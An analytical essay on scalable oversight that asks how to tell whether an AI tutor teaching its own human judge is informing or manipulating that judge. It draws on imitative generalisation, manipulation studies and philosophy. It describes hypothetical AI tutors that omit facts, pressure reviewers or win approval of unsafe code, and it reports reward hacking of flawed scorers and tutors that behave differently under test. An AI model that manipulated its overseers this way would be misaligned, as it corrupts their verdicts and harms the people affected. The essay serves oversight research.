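# How to tell teaching from manipulation when an AI instructs its overseer

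## Why an AI would be asked to teach its own judge

In some proposals for supervising advanced AI systems, the system teaches its own supervisor. It explains a subject to a person who does not know it well, and the person uses that explanation to decide whether to approve the system's work. The person may approve the work because the lesson helped them see that it is good, or because the lesson made bad work look good. Anyone who relies on the verdict needs to know which happened, but there is no established way to find out.

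The judge is the person who approves or rejects the work. The tutor is the AI system that instructs the judge, and it is often the same system whose work the judge will assess. The lesson is everything the tutor conveys: facts, rules, examples and concepts, along with what it stresses and leaves out.

### Supervising a system that knows more than its judge

Developers train AI systems partly on human feedback. People rate or compare a system's outputs, and training adjusts the system toward outputs that earn good ratings. This requires raters who can tell good work from bad, but *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) points out that people have limited knowledge and reasoning ability and a range of biases, even on questions about their own values. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes human feedback as increasingly unreliable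 as systems become more capable. The problem of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves is usually called scalable oversight.

The same name covers the methods meant to help. (It is sometimes used more broadly, as in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which applies it to the whole task of aligning models smarter than people.) *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) lists several of these methods, including having one model criticise another's output and having models break a problem into simpler parts. In debate, AI systems argue opposing positions in front of a judge. The UK AI Security Institute regards debate as a potential solution, but its paper *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input among the conditions for success, so the judge's competence still matters.

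Much of the difficulty is a shortage of time. According to *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, the central case is a system that takes a great many actions, any one of which a person would understand after a long investigation that nobody has time for. Such a judge needs a method that cuts the human time per check.

A shortage of knowledge is harder to deal with than a shortage of time. Suppose a system has learned from a huge collection of known structures how certain proteins fold. A biologist who spends a week on one of its predictions instead of an hour still has not seen the regularities it rests on. Splitting the question into small steps does not remove the problem. If an answer depends on a pattern spread over a billion examples, either the steps must cover the billion examples or somebody must condense the pattern and teach it to the judge. The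 two shortages overlap, since with unlimited time the biologist could learn the same regularities from the same data. But that would take years of training in a new specialty, and some of what a system learns from data may be more like a practised eye than like facts a person could look up.

Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, explains why asking the system directly, without teaching the judge, may fail. Developers can train a system to answer well only where people can recognise a good answer. On harder questions, the system may carry on giving the answers a human would have given, even when it has better information. A judge who hears only those answers may approve plans that look good but have serious bad consequences. Researchers call the problem of getting at the better information "eliciting latent knowledge", and they are still working out how to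 state it. Friedl et al. (2026) define it formally using diagrams of cause and influence. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* studies how models might perform well beyond the reach of human supervision, while plans that teach the judge try to extend that reach.

### Imitative generalisation

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed one such plan, "learning the prior", in 2020. Beth Barnes, who worked on it with him at OpenAI, published a simplified version the next year, called imitative generalisation. The idea is to search for written instructions that people find plausible and that explain the available data, then have people use those instructions to answer new questions.

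Barnes illustrates it with dog breeds. The developers have a set of labelled photographs, D, and an unlabelled set, D′. Their human labellers know what dogs are but cannot name most breeds, and no identification guide exists. Every husky in D stands on snow, but some huskies in D′ stand on grass. A neural network trained on D in the ordinary way may learn that a photograph with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky. That rule works perfectly on D but fails on the photographs in D′ that show huskies on grass.

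Imitative generalisation adds a third object, z, a written guide that people use to label the photographs ("a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf", and so on for each breed). The procedure is as follows.

1. People compare pairs of candidate texts and pick the more plausible one. From these choices a model learns to estimate log P(z), the human prior: how probable people find z before they look at the data.
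2. People look at a photograph x together with a candidate z and judge how likely each label y would be if z were true. A model learns to estimate log P(y | x, z), the human likelihood.
3. A search looks for the z with the highest score:

   score(z) = log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z), summed over all the labelled pairs (x, y) in D.

During the search, people keep judging the current candidates so that the estimates stay accurate for them. People then read the winning text, z\*, and use it to label a sample of photographs from D′. A final model learns from those labels and labels the rest of D′.

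The score is Bayes' rule written in logarithms. A person who could absorb all of D would give each z a probability proportional to P(z) multiplied by the probability of all the labels given z. If the examples are independent, that second factor is a product with one term per photograph, and taking logarithms turns the whole product into a sum. So z\* is the text that people would find most probable if they could study all the data. *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) sets out this derivation and adds that Christiano wanted z to express a weighted set of hypotheses, but the concrete versions of the scheme all seem to yield a single best guess.

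In the husky case, the white-pixel rule and the wolf-like-dog rule fit D equally well, so the prior has to separate them, not the second term of the score. People find it absurd to define a breed by the pale lower half of a photograph, so the wolf-like description scores higher, and a labeller who has read it recognises a husky on grass. The human reader generalises from snow to grass, and the final model only has to imitate human judgements on the same kind of photographs it trained on.

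### What has become of the proposal

Barnes called imitative generalisation more of a research proposal than an algorithm, and it has remained one. Searching over long texts is hard because text provides no gradient, the slope that ordinary training follows to reduce error. Some knowledge may also be impossible to put into words at a reasonable length. Barnes considered replacing the text with a neural network plus written annotations of its parts, but annotations can be wrong. If a circuit that detects snow were labelled "husky detector", the network would do just as well on D. She hoped people would find such a mislabelled network implausible when they looked at its structure. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes an interview in which she said the researchers had nothing in mind that seemed likely to work, though the direction looked right to her. Christiano came to think that z would have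 to resemble the structure of the original neural network, which would make it very different from a few pages of instructions.

The prior causes its own problems once z is large. If a text makes a thousand independent claims and a reader gives each a 99 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 1 in 23,000. Readers instead check a few claims at a time and form an overall impression, which can be badly wrong. *Notes on Learning the Prior* illustrates this with a four-sided die. In a version of that example, three claims about a roll are that it is 1 or 2, that it is 1 or 3, and that it is 1 or 4. Any two are both true a quarter of the time, and so are all three. If the last claim is changed to "2 or 3", any two are still both true a quarter of the time, but all three never are. A reader who checks the claims only in pairs therefore cannot tell a consistent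 text from an impossible one, and a dishonest advocate could cite the pairs as evidence that the text is consistent.

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, raised a further objection. Even if the search worked perfectly, the account of the world that predicts best might not include the concepts people care about. It might also keep the familiar words but change their meaning, which the report considers worse if the human does not notice. The report looks for any case in which a method fails, so this is an argument that imitative generalisation is not guaranteed to work. It does not show that the method would fail on the systems people actually build.

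Nobody seems to have tried the full scheme with human judges. Biddulph and colleagues (2026) report the closest experiment in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*. They improved a language model's performance by rewriting its instructions without changing its weights. One model attempted a task many times, a second model read the attempts and their scores and proposed better instructions, and the loop repeated with the best instructions so far. The scoring rules contained deliberate flaws. When the instructions led the model to exploit a flaw often, they described the trick in plain English in a significant majority of cases, more reliably than did the written reasoning of models that had learned the same trick through ordinary reinforcement learning. A commenter on the post noted big similarities to imitative generalisation, called that idea promising but underspecified, and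 knew of no empirical work on it. The forum wiki entry *Scalable oversight* lists imitative generalisation as a variant alongside debate.

In two of the experiment's three test settings, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did, which may mean that some strategies are hard to put into words. Instructions could also produce a behaviour without describing it. After the team removed the passages that told the model to flatter credulous users, a leftover line recommending jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" still tended to make the model back up users' beliefs with pseudoscience. These instructions were read by a language model, so the result does not automatically apply to people, but it is a reason to doubt that reading a lesson closely will always reveal its effects.

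### Tutoring, and where persuasion enters

A simpler method with the same goal skips the search and has the AI tutor the judge in conversation. The AI explains, gives examples, answers questions and corrects mistakes, and then the judge evaluates the work that needs a verdict. The judge's new understanding replaces z, the judge's sense of what is plausible replaces the prior, and practice on cases with known answers replaces the fit to D. Nobody has to define a space of texts or train a model of human plausibility, and ordinary chat systems can already hold the conversation. However, nobody computes a score. The AI can adapt each explanation to the judge's last reply, which is a large part of why tutoring works but also gives the AI more ways to steer the judge toward a particular verdict.

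*Eliciting latent knowledge* also examined this route, as a plan in which AI assistants help people do science faster. It objected that an AI that can explain why a protein folds as it does may take far more computing power to train than one that only predicts the fold, so the explanation may lag behind the system it is meant to explain. It assumed for the sake of that argument that the assistants describe their findings honestly, but acknowledged that they might not. A judge who relies on an AI tutor in practice cannot make that assumption.

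The score from imitative generalisation shows how persuasion can enter even when nobody intends it. The figures below are invented for illustration and use natural logarithms, so numbers closer to zero are better.

| Instructions | Human prior | Fit to the labelled data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | −20 | −100 | −120 |
| More appealing | −12 | −104 | −116 |

The appealing text wins although it explains the data worse. The data favour the accurate text by 4 on this scale, a factor of about 55, but the prior favours the appealing text by 8, a factor of roughly 3,000.

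Such an outcome can be legitimate, because a prior is supposed to be able to overrule a slightly better fit. People relied on their sense of what is plausible when they rejected the white-pixel rule. The outcome is a mistake when readers give a text −12 because it is short, familiar or flattering to them, rather than because it is likely. If they had not been swayed by those qualities and had given it −18, its total would have been −122 and the accurate text would have won. A search makes this error more common than chance would, because it keeps the highest-scoring of many candidates, and overrating a text raises its score.

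More labelled examples of the same kind help up to a point. With twice as many, the two texts in the table tie at −220, and with three times as many, the accurate one leads, −320 to −324. This works only because the appealing text makes errors that show up in D. The husky rules agreed on every labelled example and differed only on the new questions, which were the ones the judge needed a lesson for. No amount of extra data of the old kind can separate two such texts, so the choice between them depends only on how plausible humans find each one.

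In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe that debate gives models an incentive to persuade the judge, which may not always align with epistemic aims. An AI tutor has the same incentive if its student will judge its work and its training rewards approval. Lang and Forré propose interpreting human feedback with a model of what the evaluator believes about the AI's behaviour. Teaching complicates this because it changes those beliefs.

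### A reviewer and an unfamiliar codebase

In a hypothetical case, a payments company has taken over a large body of software from another firm. Its reviewer is an experienced programmer who has never worked on this code. An AI system has read all of it, including the record of past changes and the failures that followed some of them. The AI teaches the reviewer how to recognise a safe change, and the reviewer then approves or rejects new changes written by the same AI. The company could look for a separate tutor, but the system that wrote the changes is likely to know most about them.

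Past changes with known outcomes are D, the new changes are D′, and the lesson is z. An accurate lesson might be that a change is safe if no other part of the program reads the data it alters, followed by a long list of data that several parts share. A more appealing lesson would be that a change is safe if it stays inside one module and passes the automatic tests. This rule is short, sounds familiar to programmers, and is wrong about only a handful of the past failures. But if many of the AI's new changes stay inside one module and also alter shared data, a reviewer who has learned the appealing rule will approve changes that break the payment system. This can happen without the AI planning it, because if its developers reward it whenever a reviewer approves, training will favour lessons that raise approval.

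Suppose the reviewer approved six changes in ten before the lesson and nine in ten after it. The reviewer may have stopped rejecting sound work just because it was unfamiliar, or may have lost some useful caution. The approval rate would be the same in both cases, and the reviewer might feel equally well informed. Waiting to see which changes fail would eventually show which explanation is right, but it would allow the failures that the review was meant to prevent.

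So the company needs to tell, before it relies on the verdicts, whether the lesson informed the reviewer or steered them. Philosophy offers three criteria. A lesson is manipulative under the bypass criterion if it works without engaging the reviewer's ability to weigh reasons. It is legitimate under the endorsement criterion if the reviewer would approve of it on informed reflection. It is legitimate under the sensitivity criterion only if the reviewer would not have formed the resulting belief if that belief were false.

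## What has to be settled before a lesson can be judged

Before applying any of these criteria, an assessor has to decide what counts as the lesson, which changes in the judge matter, and what to compare them with. The assessor also has to decide whether to look for a bad aim, training that rewards misleading people, or only a bad result. No accepted standard settles these choices, and they can determine whether a tutor passes or fails.

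### A sentence, a lesson or a course

Checking individual sentences is the easiest option, because a program can read thousands of them. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind did something close to this in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They had a language model read each reply in a set of conversations and flag any of eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception.

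But a lesson can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of someone who does not want you to board a plane and tells you about real recent crashes. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, notes that a manipulator can bury the relevant facts under so many irrelevant ones that the victim cannot concentrate on what matters. A lesson can also leave out a relevant fact, and checking each sentence would not reveal the omission. In the software case, the tutor could truthfully teach that changes inside one module have rarely caused failures, but never mention the data that several modules share. An assessor who compared the whole lesson with the list of past failures would notice the gap.

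Some problems show up only over a whole course. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender system cannot addict a user in one step but might do so over many. A tutor might spend one week on how cleanly the modules are separated and another on changes that went well. By the time it mentions shared data, the reviewer may think of shared data as a rare exception, although each session would look fair on its own. But assessing a whole course is slow. Each reviewer who takes a course provides only one result, and during those weeks the reviewer also learns from colleagues and from the code. The payments company could check sentences for falsehoods, check lessons for omissions, and test the reviewer before and after the course. If the tutor keeps teaching while the reviewer works, the course has no clear end and the company would have to repeat the test.

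### Which changes in the judge matter

A lesson can change what the reviewer believes about the code, the concepts they use to sort changes into safe and unsafe, how far they trust the tutor, and how much risk they will accept for a faster release. Beliefs are the easiest to check, because the company can compare them with past failures. Concepts are harder to check, because a reviewer who has learned to call every one-module change "contained" may believe nothing false about a particular change and still overlook the shared data.

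Trust needs to be measured separately because it affects every later verdict. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) includes among its examples of manipulation an AI that makes a person doubt their own judgement so that they will rely on its advice. But a tutor can have good reason to lower a pupil's confidence, since an experienced programmer may well be overconfident about unfamiliar code. The company could ask the reviewer how often they expect themselves and the tutor to be right, then compare both answers with how often each was right on old changes. If the reviewer now underrates themselves and overrates the tutor, the lesson has made them more dependent on the tutor than the record justifies.

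Some researchers have proposed avoiding these distinctions by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues reply that a system that chooses the order of maths exercises exists to influence students and would be useless if it did not. They also discuss a narrower approach, where designers mark out a "delicate state", the parts of a person that the system should have no incentive to change. Deciding what belongs in it is difficult. The payments company might let the tutor change the reviewer's beliefs about the code, but not the reviewer's view of how bad a failed payment is.

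A lesson can also affect beliefs and actions differently, so the company should measure both. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which the team had instructed to promote one side. They rated their position from 0 to 100 before and after, then could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. On policy and health, the Indian participants were more likely to commit to action even though their beliefs strengthened less often. A reviewer might likewise approve more changes after a lesson without becoming any surer that the changes are safe.

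### What to compare the lesson with

The simplest comparison is with the same person before the lesson. Carroll and colleagues object to treating every significant departure from that starting point as harm, because people also change for other reasons, often for the better. One can instead estimate how the person would have changed without the AI, but that requires defining "without the AI". For a social media feed, it could mean random posts, a competitor's feed or no platform.

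The reviewer's case has the same problem. In the earlier example, approvals rose from six in ten to nine in ten. Those figures are invented, as are the ones below.

| Comparison | Approvals without the AI's lesson | Apparent effect of the AI's lesson |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 60 per cent | 30 points |
| The previous firm's manual | 75 per cent | 15 points |
| An engineer from the previous firm | 85 per cent | 5 points |

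Comparing the AI's lesson with no lesson shows the full effect of the teaching but doesn't separate knowledge from persuasion. A manual is cheap and the same for everyone, but it may be out of date and can't answer questions. An engineer with no stake in the new changes is the closest to a neutral teacher but may know less than the AI, so any remaining difference could reflect better teaching by the AI. None of the percentages shows whether the extra approvals were correct.

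Akbulut and colleagues ran into this problem. Their comparison group read information cards that were as one-sided as the model, so the study did not compare the AI with balanced information. The cards on health were unusually effective, perhaps because the team presented them as reviews from focus groups. On that topic, a model with a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate strengthened people's beliefs less often than the cards did. The researchers acknowledge that the model may have looked weak partly because the cards were strong.

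Even a neutral teacher has to present some fact first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when they hear of a 90 per cent survival rate than when they hear of a 10 per cent death rate. Some philosophers argue that because a doctor has to choose one wording or the other, choosing deliberately is not manipulative. The article gives a counterexample in which a man on a packed train cannot avoid bumping into people, but is not thereby entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door. So the company should not excuse a slanted lesson on the grounds that every lesson has some slant. It could teach several reviewers the same facts in different orders and see how much their verdicts vary.

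### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues find four notions in definitions of AI manipulation, each hard to measure. One is incentive. A system has an incentive to do something if doing it raises its reward in training. Researchers look for incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from the system's decisions, through the parts of the world they affect, to its reward. If a path from a decision to the reward passes through some feature of the world, the system has an incentive to control that feature.

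In the software case, a path runs from the lesson to the reviewer's beliefs, then to the approval, then to the reward. The company can learn this from the tutor's training records without guessing what happens inside the tutor. The path would still pass through the reviewer's beliefs if the developers rewarded only correct verdicts, because a good lesson also works by changing beliefs. The difference depends on which beliefs lead to the reward. If every approval is rewarded, the tutor gets the same reward for an approval based on false confidence as for one based on knowledge.

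An incentive to manipulate does not show that a system manipulates. The system may never discover the rewarded behavior in training, and a model can also learn manipulative habits without any incentive, by imitating its training text. Carroll and colleagues add that it is often unclear which variables belong in the diagram used to identify incentives, and in 2023 they knew of no work that had applied this method to language models.

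They use intent to separate systems that reliably act on their incentives from systems that mislead by accident. In their sense, a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They discuss a formal proposal by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, in which an action the system took is roughly intended if the system had alternatives and, given its own picture of the world, could expect none of them to serve its goals better. This last condition is very hard to check in language models, because they do not store their goals or their picture of the world in a form that an assessor can simply read.

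Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as often covert and says it exploits weaknesses in people's judgment. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably a precondition for manipulation, because someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Asking people whether a system influenced them is unreliable, because they may not know and the question itself can prompt a yes.

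The reviewer knows that the tutor is trying to change their beliefs, and has agreed to it, but cannot see what the tutor left out. This is true of every pupil to some extent, because someone who already knew what a lesson omitted would have little need for it. The assessor therefore has to specify what the reviewer must know, which at a minimum could include who wrote the changes and what the tutor's developers rewarded.

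Harm depends on what would otherwise have happened, so we again have to choose a comparison. We also have to agree on which changes are bad. Akbulut and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. In a review, most of the harm falls on people other than the reviewer the tutor misled, so a definition based only on the reviewer's own interests would leave most of it out.

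### What philosophers mean by manipulation

Most philosophical accounts describe manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Subliminal advertising would clearly bypass reason if it worked the way people imagine, but "bypassing" is hard to define in a way that covers everyday manipulation without condemning every appeal to emotion. Trickery leads someone into a false belief, a misplaced emotion or attention to the wrong thing, as when Iago deceives Othello. It does not obviously cover nagging or peer pressure, where the target can see what is going on. Those cases fit the account of manipulation as pressure short of coercion, which also covers a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug.

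A tutor could show the reviewer hundreds of safe one-module changes so quickly that approving them becomes a habit. It could leave out the failures. Or it could answer every rejection with a long list of questions, so that approving is less work than rejecting.

Kenton and colleagues combine the three accounts. They call an AI's communication manipulative if a person registers something from the AI and responds in a way that benefits it, as a result of any of these causes:

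1. the person's rational deliberation has been bypassed;
2. the person has adopted a faulty mental state;
3. the person is under pressure, because the AI imposes a cost for not doing what it says.

"Benefits" can simply mean that the response improves the AI's score on its training objective. This condition separates manipulation from error. Suppose the tutor teaches a false rule that makes the reviewer reject good changes. Approvals fall and the tutor gains nothing, so the lesson counts as a mistake under this definition. If the false rule raises approvals, the lesson counts as manipulative, even if the tutor had no intent. The distinction is useful to developers, who can change what they reward more easily than they can eliminate every error. It matters less to the payments company, which cannot rely on the reviewer's verdicts in either case.

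Kenton and colleagues admit that their definition may be too broad. It can include graphic images of the dangers of smoking, jokes that briefly mislead and stories with plot twists. They would rather know about harmless cases than miss harmful ones.

Listing three causes does not explain what they have in common. In 2025 Noggle proposed that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake. In trickery the mistake is a faulty mental state, and in pressure it is akrasia, which means acting against one's own better judgement. An example is a patient who takes a drug he thinks is wrong for him to avoid conflict with his doctor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article leaves open whether this explanation of pressure will convince people. The patient might sensibly decide that his doctor's goodwill is worth the side effects, and then it is hard to say what mistake he made.

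On Noggle's account, an assessor looks for a particular mistake and for evidence that the lesson worked by producing it. A reviewer who approves a change to shared data because it stays inside one module has made such a mistake. But recognising the mistake takes somebody who knows the right answer, and for new changes there may be no such person. A mistake alone also does not prove manipulation, because an honest teacher with outdated notes causes mistakes too.

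### If manipulation has no definition

Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, describes the essence of manipulation as treating people as if they were machines. He does not think any set of necessary and sufficient conditions captures it. In his view, influences are more or less manipulative depending on how many of certain features they have and how strongly, with no sharp line between manipulation and other influence. The features include an intention to work the person like a mechanism, getting into their head, exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, lack of transparency, unwanted effects, and departure from what one would expect in the situation.

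If Cohen is right, no single check can certify that a lesson is free of manipulation. An assessor would have to report several features separately and decide in advance how much of each is acceptable for the job. Combining them into one score would be risky, because a lesson could do well on most of them and still contain one omission that makes the reviewer's verdicts worthless. Some features also depend on the company. If it tells the reviewer that the tutor wrote the changes under review, the lesson becomes more transparent even though its text stays the same.

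Cohen also denies that manipulation is typically bad. He says it is manipulation to calm someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a social encounter goes well. A tutor that encouraged a nervous reviewer might be manipulating in this sense, but that alone would give the company no reason to discard the reviewer's verdicts.

A lesson can be assessed without a definition of manipulation. Anne Barnhill, another philosopher, suggests that for many practical purposes, identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether that kind of influence is a problem is more useful than settling the definition. The company can find out whether its reviewer accepts false claims about the code as readily as true ones, even if philosophers never agree on whether to call the lesson manipulative.

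### The tutor's intent or the lesson's effect

In his 1996 paper, Noggle argued that manipulation depends on intent. The same conditioning technique can be therapy or brainwashing, and the same vivid description can be moral persuasion or playing on someone's emotions. The difference is whether the influencer is trying to move the other person toward or away from what the influencer considers ideal for them. Lying also depends on intent, since someone who sincerely says something false has not lied.

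Noggle accepted that intent is very hard to establish. To tell whether Smith is manipulating Jones into anger, we have to know how much anger Smith thinks the situation deserves, how angry Smith thinks Jones already is, and what effect Smith expects to have. Noggle thought the manipulator, at least, could always tell, and he counted this as an advantage of his definition. But an AI tutor may have no settled view of what its pupil ought to believe, or may have one that nobody knows how to find. Asking the tutor does not solve the problem because, as Kenton and colleagues observe, we would not know whether to trust its answer.

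A test of intent also passes some lessons that the company needs to catch. Noggle concluded that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is not manipulating anyone, although the behaviour may be worse than manipulation. By the same reasoning, a tutor that sincerely accepted the one-module rule would not be manipulating the reviewer by teaching it, but the payments would still fail.

Some philosophers think manipulation requires less than full intent. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to aim at getting someone to do something while being reckless about the means. Michael Klenk describes manipulation as influencing people without caring whether the method reveals reasons to them. By a similar standard, an algorithm could be called manipulative if its designers took too little care to prevent manipulation. The company could check whether the developers rewarded approvals and whether they ever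 tested what reviewers believed after a lesson.

Judging a lesson only by its effects avoids the question of what the tutor's goal is. Christian Tarsney's definition, discussed below with the endorsement criterion, takes this approach. But systems can have similar effects while influencing people in different ways. Akbulut and colleagues told the model to use manipulative cues in one version of their experiment. In another, they gave it a hidden goal and told it not to deceive, but did not tell it to use the cues. In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of replies contained a cue in the first version and 8.8 per cent in the second. On policy, both versions influenced people more than the cards did on most measures, and the team found no significant difference between the two. On investments, however, the version told to use the cues strengthened people's beliefs significantly more often,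 and on health it changed more people's minds.

Someone judging by the policy results alone would have rated the two versions about equally, although one used the cues more than three times as often. Counting cues alone would also have been misleading, because appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while disparaging other groups and casting doubt on people's surroundings were associated with more. These correlations are exploratory, since the team did not correct them for the number of comparisons. None of the eight cues covers leaving out relevant facts, which is the main fault in the lesson about one-module changes.

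Manipulation can also produce a good result. If the tutor flatters the reviewer into approving a sound change, the verdict is correct, but flattery would have worked just as well for an unsound one. And the results won't show an attempt at manipulation that fails on this reviewer, though a more capable tutor might succeed with it later.

The payments company should probably start with effects, because they determine whether it can use the verdicts, and then examine incentives, because training records can reveal them. It could mostly leave intent aside unless it had reason to think the tutor behaved differently when tested. In that case, good test results would be weak evidence of how the tutor taught when nobody was checking.

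### Teaching and indoctrination

Philosophers of education have faced a similar choice in distinguishing teaching from indoctrination. Ivan Snook, in *Indoctrination and Education* (1972), defined indoctrination by the teacher's intent that the pupil believe something regardless of the evidence. Others focused on method, such as drill or intimidation, or on content, arguing that only doctrines can be indoctrinated. Method is a doubtful guide because much harmless teaching uses drill, and a reviewer might reasonably memorise a list of shared data. Content is no better, because a tutor could teach a rule about software modules, which is not a doctrine in the usual sense, in a way that made the reviewer ignore counterexamples.

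Harvey Siegel, in *Educating Reason* (1988), emphasized how the pupil ends up holding the belief. An indoctrinated pupil holds it without regard to evidence and does not revise it when the evidence changes. Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena, in a 2009 essay, also focused on the closed mind that indoctrination produces, which a sincere teacher can cause unintentionally. This approach suits an AI tutor because an assessor can test the outcome without knowing what the tutor intended. For example, the company could show the reviewer a one-module change that caused a serious failure and see whether the reviewer revises the rule.

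Passing that test would not be enough, because a reviewer who is willing to follow the evidence can still reach the wrong conclusion if the tutor chooses all the evidence they see. In *The Language of Education* (1960), Israel Scheffler held that teaching requires the teacher, at least at some points, to submit to the pupil's independent judgement and demand for reasons. A tutor that met this standard would explain why a rule holds, answer objections and let the reviewer try the rule on past changes that the tutor had not selected. To judge the lesson independently, the reviewer would also need some knowledge that did not come from the tutor, such as the original failure reports.

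## Does the lesson work through the judge's own reasoning?

Demanding reasons, as Scheffler wanted pupils to do, protects a reviewer only if the tutor influences the reviewer through those reasons. The bypass criterion is based on this idea, but philosophers disagree about what counts as bypassing someone's capacity to weigh reasons. Almost no lesson would fail the criterion if bypassing were defined strictly, and much ordinary teaching would fail if it were defined loosely.

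### No deliberation at all

On the strictest reading, an influence bypasses reason only if the target's judgement plays no part in what they do next. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) takes two examples from other philosophers. Harry Frankfurt imagined a man whose equipment lets him control what happens in someone else's brain, and so what that person chooses. In a story by Alfred Mele, a dean who wants a lecturer to work harder hires psychologists to brainwash her.

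A written lesson cannot do anything like this. The closest a tutor could come is a rapid drill that makes approval a habit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that so strict a definition would also exclude guilt trips and nagging, because neither completely shuts down the target's deliberation.

Gorin's counterexample is a politician named Jones, who needs the votes of religious conservatives. Jones doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture whenever he promotes his platform. Voters infer from the quotations that he is like them and treat this as a reason to vote for him. He has plausibly manipulated them, yet his plan depends on their ability to reason from the quotations to that conclusion. A tutor could do much the same by praising the coding rules a reviewer already follows, so that the reviewer infers that the tutor shares their standards.

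One could reply that Jones subverted the voters' reasoning, making it work badly, rather than bypassing it. Gorin considers several versions of this reply. One is that manipulators interfere directly with people's ability to think. This fits officials who frighten the public before proposing a security law, but not a doctor who puts a patient off a treatment by quoting its death rate instead of its survival rate, since the doctor only exploits a bias the patient already had.

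Perhaps, then, manipulators lead people away from what they really have reason to do. Against this, Gorin describes a candidate named Green, who cares only about global warming but knows she would lose if she campaigned on it. She adopts whatever other policies are popular, argues for them persuasively, wins, and then pursues the climate policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin adds that the popular policies may even be the right ones, so that people voted for her for good reasons. He still thinks she manipulated them, and concludes that someone can manipulate another person using nothing but good reasons and sound arguments. What matters to a manipulator is whether a reason works, and good reasons often do. (Gorin's own account, which asks whether an influence tracks reasons, belongs with the sensitivity criterion.)

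Not everyone will agree that Green is a manipulator, since politicians routinely stress their popular policies. But Jones and Green both conceal something their voters would want to know, which suggests the fault may lie in the concealment.

### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. It contrasts this with coercion, where the victim knows what is happening and can explain the decision afterwards, as when someone hands over money at gunpoint. A manipulated person does not fully understand why they acted as they did. Under this definition, the test is awareness rather than rationality, so someone can decide rationally and still be manipulated.

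They illustrate this with a person who loves martinis, worries about gaining weight, and agrees that an evening of drinking would be a bad idea. Her friends secretly arrange to post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them, and she decides not to drink. On this account the friends have manipulated her, even though she herself thinks the decision is better. If other friends openly parade martinis in front of her and she gives in, they have not manipulated her, because she could see what they were doing and take it into account. A companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, adds that online manipulators target and exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions.

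This account is hard to apply to tutoring because much of teaching is hidden in this sense. A reviewer who studies twenty past changes that the AI picked out of ten thousand cannot easily find out why it chose those, and the same would be true if an excellent human teacher had picked them. The wider the capability gap (the difference between the tutor's and the judge's knowledge and reasoning), the more of the lesson is hidden. The account therefore either classes every lesson from a much more capable tutor as manipulation or needs a further rule about which hidden choices matter.

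It also seems to miss manipulation that happens in the open. Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, describes Janice, who has booked a trip to Brazil. Her father thinks she should save the money, and he spends a weekend telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear. Janice feels guilty and cancels. She may know what he is doing and how, but it still works. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, also thinks manipulation need not be covert, since advertisements and political messages can manipulate people who know what they are looking at.

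People can be manipulated even when they know what the manipulator intends. Some philosophers say the intention must be hidden, which fits Iago, who poses as Othello's friend. But when a teenager nags for a new phone, the parents know exactly what the teenager wants. Similarly, a reviewer who knows why the AI keeps asking questions may still approve a change late on a Friday to stop the questions.

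The company also cannot assume that an independent-minded reviewer is safe from manipulation. *Online Manipulation* treats manipulation as a threat to autonomy, the capacity to govern one's own decisions. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that someone can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, and that only empirical testing could show whether manipulative technology makes people less autonomous.

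### Non-rational influence

On a looser reading, a target can deliberate and still be manipulated, if something other than a reason influences the deliberation. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". This covers Janice, whose father frightened and shamed her but told her nothing about Brazil that she had not already considered.

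It also covers much that nobody minds. People dress up for interviews, although a good suit is little evidence of what someone is like on an ordinary working day. People who appeal to the Golden Rule ask others to imagine being on the receiving end. Barnhill compares a nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient to get him to take his heart medicine with someone who asks for a date in a flirtatious way. She regards only the nurse as manipulative, although both flirt. A vivid story from the AI tutor about a customer who paid the same bill twice might add no information about the code but still lead the reviewer to take shared data as seriously as it deserves.

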